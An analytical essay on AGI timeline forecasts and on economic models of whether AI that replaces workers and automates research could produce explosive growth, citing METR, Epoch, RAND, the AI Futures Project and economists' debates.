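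Dwarkesh Patel has been one of the main people making this objection. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says that the inability to learn on the job does hold models back, and calls it "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. But he now thinks AI can automate AI research without that ability, and expects the resulting burst of progress to produce systems that match human experts in every field. If he is right, automated research could begin before anyone solves on-the-job learning, and the automated researchers could then solve it themselves.

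There are simpler ways to work around models' inability to learn on the job. Models can read increasingly long records, and keeping its earlier reasoning was enough for GPT-6 Astra on the short ARC-AGI-3 games. A company could also regularly retrain a model on records of the company's work. But no one has shown that either approach can replace what a worker learns in six months on the job, and there is no trend line for on-the-job learning comparable to METR's.

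The other large doubt is whether AI can learn to do work that nobody can grade quickly. In reinforcement learning, the method behind most recent gains in mathematics and programming, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works well for proofs and code but badly for choosing a business strategy, which a firm can try only once and which may take years to prove right or wrong. In another interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson and Patel discussed the same problem within mathematics, where it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a good one.

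In November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch similarly found that models are bad at identifying key results and overrate their own work.

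Patel replies in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that this kind of judgement may matter less than people think. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that there was very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway. Mathematicians want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to them, but AI companies just want methods that make models better, and they can test whether a method works. Patel gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

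This is a good argument that AI can do much of AI research, but a proof checker costs almost nothing to run, whereas a large training experiment can cost millions of dollars and take weeks. Someone has to decide which experiments to fund, and METR's results suggest that models are still bad at such decisions. The argument also applies to other occupations only indirectly. If automated research turns out to be slow, or doesn't produce models that learn and judge better, companies could have excellent automated programmers for years without AGI.

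### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, think the debate puts too much weight on what the models can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Methods can improve quickly while the other two move at their usual pace. For example, factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around them.

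Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, such as in medicine. They also distrust benchmarks, for a reason close to Naam's. Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can practise law, since lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. They doubt that faster thinking alone can greatly speed up research that depends on slow experiments with people, such as drug trials. As AI takes over more tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's jobs to shift towards specifying, checking and controlling what it does.

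The electric motor is a weaker comparison for AGI than for today's tools, because an AI that could do a manager's or an engineer's job could help reorganise the firm around itself, which a motor could not do for a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less accept this. In late 2025 they wrote an essay for Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others from the opposing camp. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon. They still disagree about how likely it is to do so.

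Events in 2026 have given each side some support. AI has solved famous problems and rewritten very large programs far sooner than one would expect if change were gradual. But it still fails at much of the loosely defined work that makes up most jobs. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November that METR's move towards more creative tests was welcome and that the models' poor results on open-ended tasks were no surprise.

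### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, has the best-documented forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. Its members became well known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superhuman. Many readers took this as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo and his coauthors later explained that 2027 was their most likely year, and that their median dates, by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

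The group has since moved its forecasts both earlier and later, and they cover different milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is the equivalent for research staff. The last milestone in the table is close to AGI as defined here, at least for work on a computer.

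| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman AI | 2027 the most likely year, medians later |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 percent before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 (all members) |
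| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast from 2029 to 2028. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier. They also admitted that time horizons are a poor basis for such forecasts, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

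The large change came in November, after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) converts this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. The group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. The group then projected the new figure forward in several ways, which gave dates for a superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028.

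The agreement among those dates is weaker evidence than it seems, since most of the calculations start from the same few facts about one company. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The forecasts are also very sensitive to assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one setting in the AI Futures model, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model has 8 settings instead of 33 and predicts almost complete automation of AI research around 2032.

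Other people also revised their timelines because of the same METR report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many revisions from the two weeks after it appeared. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there was a one in three chance of superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slowed development down. OpenAI is a little more cautious about its own plans. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its target of an automated "research intern", which can do defined tasks that take a skilled person a few days. It hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

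Patel used to argue for longer timelines. In an earlier interview on the Limitless Podcast, Patel gave AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2040, and earlier in 2026 would still have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The biggest reason for the change was how quickly AI went from failing at school competitions to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Two other reasons were METR's report and an Anthropic figure that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

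The economist Ege Erdil is much less convinced by the same evidence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is much sooner than he and Tamay Besiroglu suggested in a 2025 podcast episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They argued in the episode that the Industrial Revolution needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as better engines, and that very smart AI would likewise be only one part of a larger transformation.

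Surveys of AI researchers give later dates still, but the dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50 percent until 2116. The two questions describe almost the same achievement, so a gap of 69 years suggests that many respondents hadn't thought it through. The survey is also three years old, which is a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

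Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a question on when "the first general AI system" will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced." To count, a single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, do well on a broad academic exam, and solve nearly all of a set of interview-level programming problems. In December 2024 the pooled forecast gave a 25 percent chance of this by 2027 and 50 percent by 2031. An AI could meet these conditions and still be unable to hold down a job, so such a system should arrive before AGI in the sense that matters for growth.

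The trends make it likely that by 2030 AI will be able to do most self-contained computer work with a clear right answer. AGI also needs learning and judgement, which will determine when it arrives, but forecasters have no good trend for either and are mostly guessing. Arrival before 2030 is a serious possibility, but the evidence doesn't justify the confidence of those who predict the earliest dates. Erdil's 2040 is easier to defend as a middle estimate for AI replacing workers across the whole economy than for AI replacing desk workers.

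### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have both overestimated and underestimated how fast AI would progress. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, was too optimistic in 1965 when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ many radiologists.

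Recent forecasts of specific, measurable abilities have more often been too slow than too fast. *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a 2025 talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, extended METR's seven-month doubling trend and projected that models would manage a full day's work, with 50 percent success, in early 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, roughly a year earlier than projected.

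Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came closer by allowing for a faster trend, but still underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra called these forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By November, the horizon was about a working week, at the upper end of Cotra's range.

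Some forecasts on the same measure overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reviewed arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of between two and four hours, depending on the version of METR's tasks used. Progress had still been about 50 percent faster than the historical rate.

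*AI 2027* has a mixed record. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised their estimate to about 75 percent. Yet if METR is right about Anthropic, the effect of AI on research is five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true because *AI 2027* assumed that AI would need higher scores than it actually needed to speed up research that much.

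The debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil produced some predictions that can soon be tested. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Another year of progress at the present rate would probably be enough to fulfill Erdil's predictions but not Kokotajlo's.

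## Why growth could explode if machines replace workers

Economists call an input accumulable if people can increase it by investing part of what the economy produces. Machines are accumulable and workers aren't, but AI that could do workers' jobs would make labour accumulable too. This is how most models that produce explosive growth generate it.

### Why more machines normally bring less and less

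In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) imagines building a billion top-quality laptops and giving them to the workers who would gain most from them. A second billion would still help a little. Once the world had ten billion, another billion would hardly matter, because a laptop needs someone to use it.

The same thing happens with machines in general. In a textbook model where 40 percent of national income goes to the owners of capital, doubling the number of machines with the same workforce raises output by 32 percent. A second doubling adds another 32 percent but takes twice as many new machines. If a country saves 25 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital each year and never improves its technology, growth stops once capital is worth five years of output, because all the saving then goes to replacing worn-out machines.

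Now suppose that an AI can do anything a person could do with the laptop. A firm can then buy both the laptop and its user, so it no longer runs out of users. (Strictly, the firm accumulates chips and robots, and the AI worker is a program running on them that the firm can copy or switch off.) Davidson describes the result as a loop in which machines create wealth, people invest some of it in more machines, and those machines create more wealth. This loop already exists, but the shortage of workers keeps it weak.

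### How much the loop adds to growth

A simple calculation shows how its strength depends on the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of machines and buildings. With a constant workforce, output growth equals TFP growth plus the capital share times the growth of capital. Over long periods capital grows about as fast as output, because people invest a fairly steady fraction of what they produce. Using the same growth rate for both and rearranging gives:

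long-run growth per person = TFP growth / (1 − capital share)

This assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, which means machines can replace workers just easily enough that capital's share of income stays the same however many machines there are.

If TFP grows 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 1.7 percent a year with a capital share of 0.4 and 10 percent with a share of 0.9. The difference comes entirely from reinvestment. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent, which allows investment in 1 percent more machines. With a share of 0.4, those machines raise output by another 0.4 percent, which allows enough new machines to add 0.16 percent, and so on, for a total of 1.7 percent. With a share of 0.9, the series is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10 percent.

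However, growth could take many decades to reach its long-run rate. Suppose an economy has capital worth 3.5 years of output, a fairly typical ratio for a rich country, and the same saving and depreciation as before. Its capital share jumps overnight from 0.4 to 0.9, and the jump itself leaves output unchanged. Growth would be 2.9 percent at first, 3.7 percent after 15 years and 5.4 percent after 50. So someone can accept the textbook route to 10 percent growth and still agree with Moll and Imas that it won't happen in the next 10 to 15 years. To get there sooner, automation would also have to make production much cheaper immediately.

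### Why full automation is not enough

If machines did everything, the capital share would be 1 and the formula above would divide by zero. Growth would then depend on how much output each dollar of capital produced:

growth = saving rate × (output / capital) − depreciation

If an economy saves 25 percent of its output, has capital worth 3.5 years of output and loses 5 percent of that capital to depreciation each year, it grows by 25 / 3.5 − 5, or about 2 percent a year. An economy could therefore replace every worker and grow no faster than the United States does now. To grow by 10 percent a year at the same saving and depreciation rates, its capital would have to be worth only about 1.7 years of output. The table shows other cases, including a saving rate of 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached.

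| Capital, in years of output | Growth if people save 25% | Growth if people save 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 3% |
| 3.5 | 2% | 6% |
| 2.5 | 5% | 11% |
| 1.7 | 10% | 19% |
| 1 | 20% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 31% | 52% |

Capital here means everything the automated economy needs, including chips, power stations, warehouses and roads. A chip that earns back its price in six months doesn't produce 30 percent growth if it also needs a building that takes twenty years to pay for itself.

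Full automation therefore leads to fast growth only if machine labour is cheap or keeps getting better. Technology that improves at a steady rate produces steady growth today, but in a fully automated economy it would raise the growth rate itself every year, because each improvement speeds up the building of all later machines. Starting from the 2 percent case, growth would take about 75 years to reach 10 percent if output per unit of capital improved by 1 percent a year. With 5 percent annual improvement, it would take 15 years, and growth would then keep rising.

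*Explosive growth from AI automation* describes a model of this kind that the economist Robin Hanson built in 2001. In the model, AI is expensive at first and does only the jobs that suit it best, and output grows at 4.3 percent a year. Once machines do most jobs, growth rises to roughly the rate at which computers improve, which Hanson put at 40 percent a year.

Trammell and Korinek, who surveyed the economic models of AI and growth, distinguish between machines that can "self-replicate", by doing all the work of producing goods and more machines, and machines that can "self-improve", by doing research. They conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. The 2 percent example shows that their conclusion depends on what the machines cost. It doesn't really contradict them,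 since its machines are expensive and never improve.

### What an AI worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu worked out how cheap the machines would need to be. In one of the models in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, technology stands still and the economy divides its investment between ordinary capital and AI workers, each able to do the job of an average American worker. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the cost of setting up one AI worker is no more than

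$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. They then estimated the actual cost by pricing hardware that matches the human brain, which by one best guess does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At 2023 prices, that hardware cost about $15,000, almost exactly the limit.

The same model gives growth rates for other costs. Erdil and Besiroglu ignored depreciation because it is small compared with 30 percent growth, but it matters a lot at lower growth rates, so the table subtracts 5 percent a year. The saving rate is 20 percent throughout.

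| Cost of one AI worker | Growth per year | Capital, in years of output |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 25% | 0.7 |
| $50,000 | 8% | 1.5 |
| $100,000 | 3% | 2.5 |
| $150,000 | 1% | 3.3 |

If AI workers cost $150,000 each, the economy would need about as much capital per dollar of output as rich countries need now, and growth would be slow. But if they cost only as much as a used car, firms would add huge numbers of them to each factory and office, and every dollar of capital would produce far more.

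The cost is very uncertain. A high estimate of the brain's computing power is ten times the one above, which would put an AI worker at $150,000 and growth at 1 percent. But Erdil and Besiroglu expected hardware prices to keep halving every two and a half years or so, which would cut the cost tenfold in a little over eight years. They also point out that software may become more efficient than the brain. The price of running AI models has fallen fast since they wrote, which suggests that the computing an AI worker needs to think will be cheap.

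Erdil and Besiroglu left robots out of the $15,000 cost of an AI worker, and noted that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the total would be $115,000 and growth in their model would be about 2 percent after depreciation. But a robot can work three shifts, which spreads its price over three workers' jobs and brings growth back up to about 8 percent. Many jobs need no robot at all, and robots should get cheaper as factories build more of them. Even so, the price of robots probably matters more now for double-digit growth than the price of AI.

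Another objection is that more workers don't necessarily make anybody richer. If a country's population doubles and its output doubles too, income per person stays the same. AI workers don't eat or buy houses, so people would get the extra output, but it might consist of more of the same things. The economist Benjamin Jones gave the example of self-driving cars in a review of Davidson's work. They would replace drivers, but building more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster and might make traffic worse. Faster trips would require somebody to invent a better way to travel.

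*Explosive growth from AI automation* concedes that explosive growth would probably be much harder if AI can't speed up research. But Erdil and Besiroglu argue that most people live far below the standard of the richest people in their own country. Raising everyone to that standard would multiply output many times without new inventions, provided land and materials didn't run out. This seems right for housing, medical care and personal services, which rich people buy in large amounts. It leaves room for a decade or so of very fast growth, and perhaps not much longer.

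### Simulations of an automated economy

The calculations so far assume that the AI workers already exist. Simulations also have to cover the years in which firms build them.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models two extremes, a "Tool World" in which AI only helps human workers and researchers, and an "Agent World" in which AI can replace them completely. The number of AI workers in Agent World depends on how much computing hardware the country has bought. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges.

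| Scenario | Average growth per year | Median growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| No further effect from AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Outcomes varied widely around the averages. In some runs Agent World grew more than ten percentage points a year faster than Tool World, while in about 2 percent of runs it grew slightly slower, because AI workers were inefficient and hardware was scarce. By 2045 Agent World's economy was on average 3.6 times the size of Tool World's, but a few enormous results raise that average. At the median growth rates it would be only about 1.7 times as large.

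Agent World's growth rate depended most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing hardware could run and what share of output the country spent on that hardware. Sytsma varied the first a thousandfold and the second from 0.3 to 10 percent. Similarly, growth in the simpler calculations above depends on what an AI worker costs and how much people invest.

RAND's median growth rate of 4.6 percent is strikingly low given its generous assumptions. Agent World has no AI accidents, political resistance or transition costs, and each AI worker is at least as productive as a person. But the figure is a 20-year average, and in most runs Agent World took 10 to 15 years to pull clearly ahead, so growth near the end was well above the average. Growth was fastest when AI had also taken over more than 90 percent of research.

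Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reaches much higher growth rates by simulating a world economy in which investment pays for computing power and better algorithms. More computing power lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and do them in large numbers. Part of the extra output then goes back into computing. During the years of automation, growth runs at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3 percent, even though tasks that AI can't yet do hold output back.

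Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho of Epoch AI tested how far they could slow growth in the model. They assumed that AI developers earn only a small part of the value they create, that investors see an even chance of automation stopping at 30 percent of tasks, and that people who lose their jobs never move to other work. Under all three assumptions, growth still reached 12 percent by the time AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

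The model's near-term results are much less believable. Its standard settings have the world economy growing 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. 2027 is weeks away, and the world economy is growing nowhere near that fast. The standard settings also make it worthwhile to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025 alone, fifty times the whole $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Employers worldwide pay about $50 trillion a year for labour, so almost any sum seems worth spending to automate it sooner. Adding the brakes on developers and investors only lowers AI's first-year share of world output from 24 percent to about 15 percent.

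Potlogea and Ho couldn't fully explain why real investors spend so much less, and they suggest that the world may be investing too little. They may be right, but GATE has a single planner decide how much to invest, rather than separate firms and investors. In the standard version, the planner knows that enough computing power will eventually automate every task. Real investors don't know this, and competitors would take much of the profit from any research a company paid for. Since the model's fast growth comes from this investment, any error in the investment also distorts the growth rate.

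*GATE* also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would make growth faster still. But it treats manual and mental tasks alike, so in the model AI can replace a plumber without a robot. Because needing a robot raises the cost of an AI worker, this is probably the more serious omission for the next 10 to 15 years. *GATE* is more useful for showing that growth could speed up long before automation is complete than for predicting when that would happen.

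### Whether growth has exploded before

All these models apply ordinary growth theory far outside the conditions economists designed it for. Supporters answer that growth has sped up enormously before. Davidson reports that ten thousand years ago the world economy took about 3,000 years to double, and that it now takes about 30. David Roodman, Davidson's colleague, fitted a curve to 12,000 years of data, and extending the curve gives explosive growth within a couple of decades.

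A curve alone is weak evidence, especially one that doesn't fit the steady growth of the richest countries since 1900. The better argument is about why growth accelerated. For most of history, people were an input that could accumulate. A better farming method fed more people, and more people came up with more ideas, including better farming methods. The economist Michael Kremer tested this account on five regions that had no contact with each other for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. If the two were unrelated, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 120.

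Around 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they got wealthier. New ideas then raised incomes instead of population, and growth settled at a steady rate. On this account, AI would restart the old process and run it faster, because copying a program takes minutes while raising a person takes twenty years.

Other economists think that growth jumped instead of building up gradually. In a model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, growth rose once, when technology got good enough for production to stop depending mainly on land. In 2000, Hanson also described history as a few sudden jumps between steady growth rates. If growth jumped only once, there is less reason to expect AI to make it jump again. The ancient data are too poor to settle the matter, and growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE until 1500. Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth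 by 2100 at 10 percent or more. His central guess is about 25 percent, though it is unstable, and he thinks a long slowdown is at least as likely.

Benjamin Jones objected to the way supporters count past accelerations. Supporters note that growth rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, and ask why it shouldn't rise tenfold again, to 30. But if growth was once 0.03 percent, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, the ratio is infinite, so the same reasoning would support growth of 300 percent or any other number. The record firmly shows a rise of about 3 percentage points, and growth at the frontier has never risen by anything like 30 points.

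Jones is right that the ratio is worthless as a forecast. But counting in percentage points would also have misled an economist in 1600, who had seen growth rise by only a fraction of a point and would have ruled out 3 percent. History shows that growth rates can change a great deal, but we can't infer from it how high they can go.

In a debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 percent chance if AI can do most or all of the tasks that people do, while the economist Matt Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent. Clancy pointed out that machines have been replacing people for more than a century, at the docks, on assembly lines and in offices where human "computers" did sums by hand. Firms could build as many of these machines as they liked, and the workers whom the machines replaced moved to other jobs, yet American growth stayed at about 2 percent.

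Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each took over a small part of production, and that engineers had to redesign everything around them. A general AI could take over many kinds of work at once with less redesign, and firms could add more of it by buying chips. Clancy still expected "a billion little bottlenecks", such as licensing rules, missing training data and the time that crops take to grow. None would prevent explosive growth alone, but together they might slow automation enough to do so. Both agreed that explosive growth would probably require automation to be complete or much faster than it has been so far.

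The worked examples help explain why growth stayed steady through the century of automation that Clancy describes. Automation didn't raise the capital share very much, because people kept finding new work that machines couldn't do, and in the textbook model a steady capital share gives steady growth. The record is therefore consistent with the model, but it shows that automating many tasks isn't the same as replacing workers. If AI does replace workers, their share of income should start to fall well before growth reaches double digits.

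## Whether AI can speed up research, including its own

An economy run by machines grows fast only if the machines are cheap or keep improving, and improving them takes research. If AI can do that research, each AI could help build a better one. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

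"Unquestionably" was too strong. Suppose each machine designs a successor that works twice as fast, and the first design takes a year. If each improvement is one and a half times as hard as the last, the second takes nine months, the third just under seven, and an endless series of them fits into four years. But if each is three times as hard as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though every machine is better than the one before. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes the same two opposing forces, self-improvement and ideas that get harder to find, and concludes that the outcome depends on the parameters.

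### Ideas get harder to find

Outside AI, research has been getting harder for a long time. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, found that US research productivity, the growth the country gets for a given amount of research, halves every 13 years. The paper concludes that the country must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate (quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation).

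This rules out a research-driven explosion only if research effort grows slowly. The number of AI researchers could grow as fast as the computing power they run on, and the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that pace, research effort could double 22 times in thirteen years instead of once.

Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by Bloom and his coauthors, which implies that 1 percent more research effort eventually raises TFP, and so output, by 0.32 percent. In their calculation, if 1 percent more machines, including AI workers, also raises output by more than 0.68 percent, the two effects add up to more than 1 percent and growth accelerates.

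The Foundation for American Innovation replies that the 0.32 would fall towards zero as the number of AI researchers grew, and that new ideas for making pizza are not necessarily new ideas for making hamburgers. The first point is hard to test because nobody has observed research effort rising a thousandfold in a few years. The second is a good reason to model different kinds of research separately.

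### A condition for accelerating growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, do this. Their economy has four activities: producing goods and services, software research (better AI programs), hardware research (better chips) and general research (everything else that raises TFP). By "explosive" they mean accelerating, whatever the speed. Growth keeps accelerating if

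fY + fS/bS + fH/bH + fA/((1 − a) × bA) > 1

Each f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over: fY in final production, fS in software research, fH in hardware research and fA in general research. The labour share is 1 − a. Each b measures diminishing returns to research. When the level of a technology doubles, the research effort needed to keep it improving at the same rate rises by a factor of 2^b.

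For software, b is about 1, so after each doubling the same percentage gain takes twice the effort. For chips, b is 0.2, so the same gain takes only 15 percent more effort. For general technology, Bloom and his coauthors put b at 3.1, so the same gain takes more than eight times the effort.

One way to interpret the condition is to suppose the economy has 1 percent more AI labour and add up the further AI labour this eventually produces. The table shows this calculation for a labour share of 60 percent.

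| Term | How extra AI labour leads to more AI labour | Value if AI did every task |
|---|---|---|
| fY | More output, part of which buys chips | 1 |
| fS/bS | Better software, so each chip runs more AI workers | 1 |
| fH/bH | Better chips, so each dollar buys more computing | 5 |
| fA/((1 − a) × bA) | Better technology elsewhere, so more output and more chips | 0.54 |

The general-research term includes the labour share because reinvestment multiplies the effect of higher TFP by 1/(1 − a), as in the formula for long-run growth above. If the four terms add up to more than 1, each increase in AI labour leads to a larger increase.

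The last column adds up to 7.54, so if AI automates the same share of every activity, the threshold that share must pass is 1/7.54, or 13 percent. If AI does only software and hardware research, the threshold is 1/6, or 17 percent of both. For hardware research alone it is 1/5, or 20 percent. For software research alone it is 1/1, so even full automation would only just reach it. Growth would also rise well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere would double the steady growth rate.

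Hardware research has such a large effect because chips have improved far more over 60 years than research effort has grown. (The summary article says automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in final production, but under this condition it has five times the effect.) The 13 percent threshold is also most sensitive to how hard chips are to improve. It would rise to 28 percent if chips became as hard to improve as software, with b equal to 1, but only to 14 percent if software became twice as hard to improve, with b equal to 2.

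A more basic assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, which means plentiful AI labour can always make up for a shortage of human labour. With a lower elasticity, each addition to the AI workforce would contribute less than the one before, because the work left to people would limit overall progress. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. They show that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but the condition then depends on the speed of automation rather than on a fixed share such as 13 percent.

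### Why the condition gives no date

Davidson and colleagues also simulated AI doing all software research and 5 percent of everything else. The four terms then come to 0.05 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.03, or 1.33, and within six years the model reaches a singularity, the point at which its equations make output infinite. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the result is best read as saying that growth would become extremely fast within those six years, until something outside the model stopped it.

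The six years start when software research is fully automated, and the model doesn't predict when that will be. The time to reach the singularity depends on how far the sum exceeds 1, and Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy just over the threshold could take many decades to get there.

A simpler case shows how sensitive the timing is. Suppose AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, and software efficiency at first doubles every eight months, roughly its recent pace. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Here, r is 1/bS.

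| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | Never |
| 1.01 | 0.7% shorter | 97 years |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 15 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 2.3 years |

An explosion would come within the decade if r were 1.2, but not in the lifetime of anyone now alive if r were 1.01. The error in any estimate of r is far larger than the difference between those two values.

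### How uncertain the software estimate is

Forethought, a research organisation where Tom Davidson works, collected estimates of r for several kinds of software in a rough note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). The estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, about 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After weighing these, Forethought gave even odds that software improvements alone would keep AI progress accelerating once AI does all the research.

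It gave better odds to two slower loops, 65 percent for AI that designs better chips and about 80 percent for AI and robots that build more of them. These odds ignore regulation and other human obstacles. The returns from the loops add up, so all three together are more likely to accelerate than any one alone. The loops with better odds also need more physical equipment. New software can spread to every data centre in a day, but factories have to make each new chip.

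In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), an economist at the research organisation GovAI, points out a problem with most of this work. Standard models treat units of research as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore sets two conditions for a software explosion. AI must become more efficient, doing more research per chip on the tasks it can already do, and more capable, doing a larger share of the tasks. Both must improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other.

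Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year while the research staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. That gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. At 0.45, each doubling of efficiency would take more than twice as long as the last, while at 2.52 the explosion would be over in about two years. The return for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold, though its range also extends below 1.

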